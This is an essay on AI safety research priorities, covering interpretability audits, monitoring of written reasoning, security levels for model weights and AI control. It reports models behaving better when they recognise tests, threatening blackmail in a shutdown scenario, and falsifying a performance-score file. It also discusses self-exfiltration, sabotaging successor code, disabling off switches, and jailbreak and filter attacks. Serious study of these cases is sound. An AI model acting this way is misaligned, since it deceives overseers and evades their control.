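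Nanda corrected his post to make clear that Amodei had not claimed interpretability was the only reliable path. In practice, they disagree about emphasis. Nanda wants to keep investing in interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because its errors probably differ from those of other methods.

Two comments under Nanda's post defend interpretability. One commenter argued that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that no explanation so far covers more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it describes, so this is a hope for the distant future. The other defence is better. Researchers often compare methods on models they have deliberately made deceptive, and asking such a model about its goals can work surprisingly well. Companies put much more effort than that into making their products sound friendly, so what a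 commercial model says about itself may be worse evidence than the experiments suggest, and the inside of the model may be better evidence by comparison.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems instead. The team thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems to make a difference, but it also explained the timing. Models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, and most existing techniques struggled with it. The team was also disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them by the two terms of the loss, how well they rebuilt the activity and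 how few features they used, but nobody knew how a given error affected the tool's usefulness. The researchers expected a detector built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but when they finally tried practical tasks, it mostly didn't. They still think sparse autoencoders are good for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal.

The team now picks a task with a checkable result, such as finding the goal another group has secretly trained into a model, and tries the simplest method first. One simple method is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognize one thing in a model's activity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

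A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends the older ambition. It argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. This is fair about basic science, but it gives a funder no way to tell a future breakthrough from a dead end. Google DeepMind concedes that the ambitious work might still succeed with more time and money, and calls it one bet among several. Its argument is about what one more researcher should work on, which is also what a funder needs to know when deciding on the next grant.

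### Reading a model's unspoken words

The strongest recent evidence that researchers can read something useful inside a large model came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. They call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a very small change in the activity there would change the activity in the last layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. On a single prompt, the calculation would mix up what a pattern generally leads the model to say with the use the model happens to make of it in that text. The average, J, turns any activity h into a ranked list of words:

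word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's final step, which gives each word a score. "Norm" rescales the numbers before that step, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

The lens can show intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, not just the next word it will write. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In 50 questions of this type, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

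The model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. The researchers made this comparison to test whether the pattern for "spider" contained a little of the pattern for "8".

They also split the model's activity for a concept into the part the lens can express, which they call the J-space, and the rest. The J-space part was much smaller, but swapping it had a much larger effect than swapping the rest.

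| Experiment | J-space part's share of the pattern | Success when researchers swapped the J-space part | Success when they swapped the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Changing the answer to a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Most of the 28% also seems to have worked through the J-space, since the figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant part of it fixed.

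The J-space does not cover everything a model does. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing.

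This is encouraging for an auditor, since a complicated plan to deceive would presumably need multi-step reasoning. It also means that a clean readout is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a bad habit that needs no deliberate reasoning might not show up. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token (a word or piece of a word) to express. The swaps are not fully dependable either. Researchers tested whether one swap would carry over to several different questions about the same thing, and it did in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength.

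Anthropic invited outside experts, including Nanda, to respond, and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's open-weight model, and got the same core results. This is better evidence than more tests on Claude would be. He expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting explanations that auditors would not have thought of. He also expects many false positives and does not think it will reliably flag everything important, though he says hardly any existing interpretability technique would.

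### Audits before release

Anthropic already uses such methods to check models before it releases them. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Google DeepMind describes it, is the clearest example of the problem Amodei described. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well in them. By comparing just two prompts, Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

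If Anthropic had not looked inside the model, it might have believed the 0%. But the 8% is less certain than it looks, because changing a model's activity can have side effects. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty in such work is showing that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognizing the test rather than from the interference itself. The simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for broad patterns as much as it supports Amodei.

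The Jacobian lens has since given a more detailed view of the same model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Unmodified, the model never threatened to blackmail him. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, it threatened blackmail some of the time. Two methods therefore support the same conclusion, but both involve changing the model, so they might share side effects.

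One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 needed no interference. Somebody asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false numbers, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. An auditor could have caught the false numbers by reading what the model did, but the lens added evidence about intent. Intent matters because an honest mistake and a deliberate fraud need different fixes. That evidence depends on how people interpret the words in the lens. For example, "realistic" appeared as the model decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks this probably means the model intended the numbers to look plausible, but other readings are possible.

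Better tests come from cases where somebody knows the right answer. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not how much, since auditors can also succeed without them. Schmidt Sciences plans a similar competition on deceptive reasoning, in which the teams looking for the problem will not know in advance what it is.

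### Whether written reasoning will stay readable

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its internal activity because it is already in words. Monitorability is the degree to which a person or another AI system can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. In his 2025 post, Nanda said that for the first very powerful systems he would probably turn to reading the written reasoning before interpretability. He thinks a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, so the text should contain the important information.

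Nanda accepts that the text can be unfaithful, and there is good evidence that it sometimes is. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who also commented on the Anthropic research, cite an earlier finding that when a language model adds two numbers, the method it describes has little to do with how it got the result. Models can also do several steps without writing any of them down. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 straight away, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. This example is harmless, but Nanda's argument covers only tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out steps, and there will be fewer of those as models improve.

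A control researcher who replied to Nanda in 2025 thought it reasonably likely that reading a model's written reasoning would not work on the models that matter most, because they might reason in a form that people can't follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of reasoning had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. This is one model from one company, and its reasoning may still be worth monitoring. But the result weakens the hope that written reasoning would make interpretability unnecessary, and it strengthens the case for having a second way to check. Disclosure matters separately, because OpenAI can study how its own model reasons far more closely than its customers can. If it had kept the result to itself, they might have gone on trusting the written reasoning as much as before.

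## What security means and why some put it first

Security has a standard definition that predates modern AI. The U.S. Code's *Title 44* defines information security as protecting information and the systems that hold it to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST publications use the same three terms. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that the people entitled to it can use it when they need to.

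A spy who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. An employee who secretly retrains the model to give bad advice on one subject breaches integrity, and someone who cuts the power to the data centre breaches availability. These properties can conflict. A developer could make a model's weights very hard to steal by keeping them on a machine with no outside connection, but then customers couldn't use the model.

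A system is secure only relative to a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. A locked office stops a passer-by but not an intelligence service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, gives an unusually concrete threat model. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who can take years and spend up to $1 billion on the attack. The threat model also determines which of the US government's rules for secure rooms apply. These differ depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

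### Four uses of the word

In AI, people use "security" for at least four kinds of protection. One is protecting a model, and whatever went into making it, from theft or tampering. The weights get most of the attention, but ideas matter too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, deals with the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. These are harder to guard than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. For training data, tampering is usually a greater worry than theft, since developers take much of it from public sources.

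Security can also mean making a model withstand hostile inputs, which is called adversarial robustness. The attacker might be a user with a jailbreak, or a stranger who hides instructions in a web page for someone's AI agent to read.

Security can also mean protecting other systems from an AI agent. A hospital that lets an agent book appointments might want to be sure it can't open patients' records. DARPA wants barriers that stop an agent from leaking secrets when it works with material at several levels of classification.

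Finally, national security means protecting a country. This is the main sense in the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute. It includes the other three when the stakes are high enough, as well as policies that have little to do with securing a model. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the US government's 2025 request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. Its response covers data centre security, but also export controls on chips and visas for foreign researchers.

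A model can need one of these kinds of protection without another. A company that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft, but a bank that runs the model still needs it to withstand hostile inputs. IFP accepts this and wants secrecy only for models with dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber-attacks and biology, and would otherwise support open models.

### Safety and security as labels

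The line between "AI safety" and "AI security" is unsettled. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a workshop for NSF, devoted a session to defining AI security and distinguishing it from cybersecurity and AI safety. Security is usually taken to assume that somebody is trying to do harm, while safety covers harm from any cause. An agent that deletes a database by mistake is therefore only a safety problem, while a competitor's theft of a harmless but valuable translation model is only a security problem.

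The theft of a model that can help people make weapons is both a security problem and a safety problem. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, lists the unauthorized copying of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, covers 12 developers and lists the security of weights among the elements their safety policies share.

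Organizations that do the same work also label it differently. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's goals, uses "security" for preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models and "safeguards" for preventing dangerous use of them. The British institute would call much of the safeguards work security too.

A misaligned model doesn't fit the distinction well, because it can be both the thing being protected and the attacker. If a model copied itself off its developer's servers, safety researchers would call it a loss of control and security engineers a breach of confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as an insider threat, like a dishonest employee.

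### Robustness as a worst case

For some systems, adversarial robustness has an exact mathematical definition. Let x be an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and y the correct answer. The model has weights θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker can add a change δ to the photograph, but the change can't be larger than ε. The developer's problem is then:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

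The part in brackets represents the attacker's choice of the permitted change that does the most damage. The developer picks the weights that make this worst-case damage smallest on average. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on the original photograph and 2.0 after the worst permitted change, while a second set has losses of 0.3 and 0.5. A developer would pick the first set under ordinary training but the second under this formula, giving up some accuracy on normal photographs to gain robustness.

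In practice, developers approximate the attacker by searching for harmful changes, then train the model on the ones they find. The search may miss the most harmful change, so a model that withstands every known attack can still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method of certification for large image models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random noise to every number in the picture, asks the model what it sees, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then can't change as long as the attacker's change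 is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28 and for 0.1 about −1.28. If the noise is 0.5 and the model says "stop sign" 90% of the time and "speed limit" the other 10%, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. (Researchers estimate the probabilities from samples, so a real certificate uses cautious values and has a small chance of being wrong.)

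The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, an attacker staying within the radius could change a single number by 0.64 or 100 numbers by 0.064 each. A typical colour picture for such a model has about 150,000 numbers. The guarantee is real but covers very little, because an attacker who spreads the change over all of them can move each by only about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

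More noise does not necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 1 doubles the radius only if the model stays equally confident. If its confidence drops to 70% against 30%, the radius shrinks to about 0.52.

For a language model, the guarantee leaves out most of what matters. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning the same. Someone who wants a model's help with a poison doesn't have to stay close to an innocent request, and can write anything and try again after every refusal. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it can cover an image in which the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. And it applies to the model as trained, so it offers no protection if an attacker planted a hidden behaviour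 during training.

### The record against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs an attack for it. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that stopped existing attacks, and others have then broken them with attacks designed for them. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argued that a decade of research had made little progress even on the simplified problem of defending against small changes to images. They thought language models had made the problem harder, because it is less clear what counts as a successful attack and harder to test a defence properly.

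DARPA expects the attackers to improve too. An AI system could probe a defence thousands of times per second and learn from each failure. DARPA therefore wants defences that make attacks harder, and shared tests of how well defences work against attackers who adapt. These goals seem more realistic than a model that nobody can fool.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, also measures security by cost. It estimates what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help from each of four frontier models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The price was "alarmingly low" for two of the four, which suggests that developers' choices make a real difference.

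Anthropic recently built an automated system to attack the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people who had competed for cash rewards. In 24 contests, covering eight questions for each of three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the human competitions took weeks to months. A company that finds its own weaknesses this quickly can fix them sooner, but outsiders may build similar systems, and they need only one weakness that the company hasn't fixed. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and hasn't yet published the details. It says it can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

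### Five levels of protection for weights

Protecting weights has more in common with ordinary computer security. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights, introduced the security scale that the field usually uses. Based on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, it lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or sending in soldiers. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an outsider full remote control of a device.

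RAND then defined five security levels (SL) by the attacker that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
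| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap with stronger security elsewhere, because a thief will look for the gap. For example, excellent encryption is little use if somebody has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure server.

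The limit on how fast data can leave relies on the size of a frontier model's weights, which can run to terabytes. At one megabyte per second, sending out one terabyte would take a thief about 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second it would take more than three years, which would give somebody a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others said it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work.

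They mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The higher levels in the table are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has shown in practice that a company with all the SL5 measures would keep such a state out.

### Where developers stand

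In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. IFP made the weaker claim that no AI training data centre had reached SL4, though it thought one could within a few years. Such claims are hard to check because companies have good reasons to hide the details of their defences.

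Since then, companies and their advisers have at least worked out much of what the top level would require. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature can run there. Each enclave is in a single building, and anything too large for its narrow outgoing connection must leave on encrypted physical media. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Some of the necessary parts don't exist yet. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep the model's memory private, and Nvidia's threat model leaves out physical attacks.

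Anthropic has published the most about its own plans. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts who can create new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic will not commit to this on its own because, it argues, if a careful company stopped to improve its defences while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. For now, it promises to maintain protections that it says guard against theft by "most attackers", which leaves open how well they would work against a determined state.

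In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, when it updated its roadmap, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into physical security. A broader hardening of its internal systems is due by July 2027. The company thinks it plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, it could have a model worth a state's best efforts to steal several months before it finishes the hardening.

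The roadmap does not claim that the company currently meets any RAND security level, and the public version is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders can conclude only that the leading developers are probably well short of SL5, since even the task force that wants it expects to need two or three more years.

### The case for putting security first

The main argument for putting the security of model weights first is that nobody can take back a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one weight leak, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time.

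A thief can remove the safeguards inside the model, and he also escapes the company's filters, monitoring and account rules, which all run on the company's machines. He pays for almost none of the research, and to run the model he needs some computers and a little knowledge of its design. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Work on transparency and control may also be no use against him, because he has no reason to keep a monitor that watches for bad behaviour or to act on an interpretability test that finds a hidden goal.

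This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any theory about what AI systems will want, and it applies whether the greater danger is misuse or misalignment. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on developers' safety plans, describes the theft of weights and misalignment as much larger problems than misuse through a company's own service, and as problems companies are much less prepared for.

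Supporters also point out that engineers already know how to do much of the work. RAND's first two levels consist mainly of the industry's existing best practices, and its recommendations for SL5 avoid measures that need new science. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds to a catalogue of controls that high-security organizations have used for years. A funder can be fairly confident that well-run engineering will make theft harder, but much less confident that another interpretability grant will lead to a reliable test for deception.

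A third argument is about international competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it prominently in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that AI companies guarded their secrets badly and that China could erase the American lead by stealing them. In his view the lead would also allow time for safety work, because a country whose rival is right behind it can't slow down without risking being overtaken. In the short term, he worried more about stolen research ideas than stolen weights.

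*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treated advanced AI more like nuclear material, to be kept from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also proposed that states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. That threat works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so complete protection against sabotage would undermine the plan. The paper therefore called for confidentiality, mainly against rogue actors, more than for security in every sense.

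IFP turned the competitive argument into a list of projects. It said that large investments in AI data centres would matter much less if a rival could easily steal what they produced. It wanted DARPA or a defence microelectronics programme to offer a prize for chip and server enclosures that resist physical tampering without slowing the chips down. It also wanted research on how to stop chips from leaking secrets through their electromagnetic emissions. Another project would use AI to make mathematical proofs of software practical, since the proof for seL4 took five years of human work. IFP also proposed that the Defense Department build and run a pilot data centre at SL4. It asked for a "grand challenge" in interpretability too, so it supports a large security programme without saying that security should come before everything else.

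### Cost, incentives and insiders

High security is expensive and slows work considerably. RAND says that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Under the draft SL5 standard, training one model across several distant data centres might not be feasible. Tight security can also keep out people who would otherwise check the company's work.

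The reply is that a company doesn't have to take on the full burden of security now. It can prepare the parts that take years, such as buildings and chips, and leave the more disruptive rules until it has a model that needs them. This is sensible only if the company recognizes early enough that it has such a model, and is then willing to slow down while its competitors don't.

Public money might also pay for security work that companies would do anyway for commercial reasons. IFP answers that the market fails here, because companies in a race fall behind if they spend enough to stop the best state-backed hackers. Companies also have too little reason to spend on security when a theft would mostly harm others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security programme costs $300 million and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the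 programme saves the company $100 million on average, so the company won't buy it. But if the theft would also cost everyone else $9 billion, the programme saves $1 billion on average in total, which is more than it costs.

Anthropic's refusal to commit to SL4 unilaterally fits this explanation. But the explanation supports making companies buy more security, and research grants are only one way to do that. IFP itself proposed that the government offer faster permits and financing for large data centres and demand security commitments in return. The claim that much of the engineering is already known supports the same conclusion. If companies know how to reach SL3 and haven't, they need money, pressure or a rule more than another university study. Research funders should concentrate on what nobody can yet build, such as chips that stay private even when an attacker physically has them.

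Defences against hostile inputs have a poor record, which is a good reason to doubt that kind of security research but little reason to doubt locks, encryption or the vetting of staff. The two kinds of security sometimes overlap. An AI company has to bring in outside data, for example, and some of it may contain attacks on its models. Thiergart and colleagues want new data quarantined until it passes automated checks and human review. They admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

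A harder objection to answer is that keeping outsiders out does nothing about a misaligned model or misuse by authorized users. A company could reach SL5 and still train a deceptive model. Its own leaders could also misuse the model, so Anthropic recommends that companies limit what even their chief executives can do with AI once it can automate top research teams.

Security can help against misaligned models partly because good security is already designed to guard against dishonest insiders. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model. For example, a narrow outgoing connection slows down a model trying to copy itself just as it slows down a spy. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. But the draft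 SL5 standard has no measures specifically for misaligned models yet, and the shared defences work better against escape than against sabotage. A model assigned to write code for training its successor can do damage without escaping, by putting a subtle flaw in the code. Network defences won't block the change, because writing that code is authorized work.

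## What control means and why some put it first

Network defences can't stop a misaligned model from misusing the access it is given to do its job, so a company also needs control. Engineers, philosophers and funders use "control" to mean several research goals, and achieving one may not help achieve another.

### Seeing a system and steering it

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, controlling a system means steering its state. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In the simplest models, it changes like this:

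x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x is the state, u is the input an operator chooses, and y is the output she can read. A describes how the state changes by itself, B determines which parts of the state the input reaches, and C determines what the output shows. The system is controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if the operator can work out the state from a series of inputs and the resulting outputs.

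Suppose the state has two numbers. At each step, the first halves and the second, which represents a worsening fault, grows by 10%, so A = diag(0.5, 1.1).

With B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1), the input affects only the first number, and the output is the sum of the two. If the state starts at (4, 1) and the operator does nothing, she reads 5 and then 3.1. Only one starting state fits both readings, because x₁ + x₂ = 5 and 0.5x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 3.1 give x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. She knows the exact size of the fault, but none of her inputs can affect it, and after 50 steps it has grown from 1 to about 117.

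With B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0), she has the opposite problem. The input now reaches both numbers, and because they change at different rates, one input can steer both. Inputs of −0.35 and then −0.825 take the state from (4, 1) to (0, 0) in two steps. But to choose those inputs she has to know that the fault started at 1, and the output shows only the first number. If the fault started at 2, the same inputs leave it at 1.21, and it keeps growing while her display reads zero.

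Engineers can check for both properties without trying out inputs. For a system with two states, they put the columns B and AB side by side in a matrix, and the system is controllable if the determinant isn't zero. For observability, they stack the rows C and CA and apply the same test. In the first case, the determinant is 0 for controllability and 0.6 for observability, and in the second case these values are reversed.

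Nobody can run this test on a large AI model, because it has billions of weights and doesn't follow equations this simple, but the distinction still applies. A company that could read its model's plans but couldn't interrupt them would be in the first position, and one that could reliably stop its model but monitored it poorly would be in the second.

### Limits, goals and responsibility

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. A hospital with an AI agent that pays its invoices could let the agent pay only approved suppliers, or it could try to train the agent to have the goal of keeping honest accounts. The limit fails if the agent finds a payment route that nobody blocked, and the training fails if it produces a goal slightly different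 from the one the hospital intended.

DARPA uses "control" in both ways. It broadly defines control as systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to alignment. Its sandbox challenge, however, assumes that the agent can't be trusted. Many safety researchers and Britain's AI Security Institute use the word only in the narrower sense of limiting the harm a system can do, whatever its goals are.

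If the hospital's agent tries to steal money but is stopped, control has failed in the broad sense and worked in the narrow sense. The two senses also call for different evidence. To show that the agent will carry out people's intentions, the hospital needs to know what the agent will try to do in untested situations. Showing that it can't do much harm requires knowing how much harm it could do if it tried, which a hired team of attackers can help to estimate.

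The Singapore AI Safety Institute instead classifies measures by timing. It puts sandboxes under development, because someone has to build them in advance, and only the later monitoring of the agent under control. It warns in its glossary that other authors use these terms differently. The 2025 edition had gone further by extending monitoring from single systems to the wider AI ecosystem, as Singaporean officials explain in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Unlike an agent, the ecosystem has no operator who can stop it.

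The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven were more interested in responsibility. In a 2018 paper prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons, they set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for using it.

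By this standard, a stop button is neither sufficient nor always necessary. An officer might have two seconds to approve each strike by a drone that can't recognize a surrender. She can stop the drone, but it fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to a fact that should matter. If nobody in the chain of command understands how it picks targets, it fails the tracing condition too. A car's airbag inflates too fast for anyone to intervene, but it responds to the right facts and its engineers can answer for it. DARPA wants AI for national security that acts too fast for traditional human oversight, so it can't rely on an officer to stop the system in time.

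### Who holds control

None of these definitions specifies which humans should have control. A system that does exactly what its operator wants will do so for a dishonest chief executive or a military junta as well as for an elected government. Better control could therefore reduce the risk of accidents but increase the danger that people will use AI to abuse power.

Someone who can direct a system has much more power than someone who can only stop it. A regulator that could shut down a company's model but couldn't give it orders could prevent some harms without gaining the use of a powerful system. A funder who worries about the concentration of power might therefore prefer research on how to shut down and limit AI systems over research on how to make them obey.

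Outsiders also need to know how AI is being used before they can intervene. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight. It suggests secure infrastructure that would let authorities track such uses above a legal threshold. It also suggests computer chips with built-in tools to prove who is running what, and where, without exposing trade secrets. This is control research in the sense that it helps people intervene, although most of it would not change how a model behaves.

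### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues warned in their list of research aims that a system with a task to finish has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell has since called the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He argues that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

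*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to remove that reason. In its model, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. The human knows what she wants but can't write it down completely. The robot can act without permission, drop the action by switching itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and she knows which it is.

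| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Drop the action | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting her decide is best because she stops only the bad action. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of asking minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = (value of asking) − max(value of acting, 0)

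Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about whether the action is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, asking would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to drop the action. But if she presses it only when the action is bad for her, a robot that wants what is good for her loses nothing by letting her. The idea is elegant because the robot leaves the switch alone out of uncertainty about its goal, without needing a special rule that tells it to.

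### When the robot stops asking

People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what asking is worth when they do. If the human makes the right decision with probability p, the robot gains 10 in the 60% of cases where the action is good and she allows it, and loses 20 in the 40% where it is bad and she allows it anyway:

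value of asking = 0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 20 = 14p − 8

If she is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 4.6. If she is right less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time, asking has negative value, so the robot drops the action and switches itself off, which is a fairly harmless failure.

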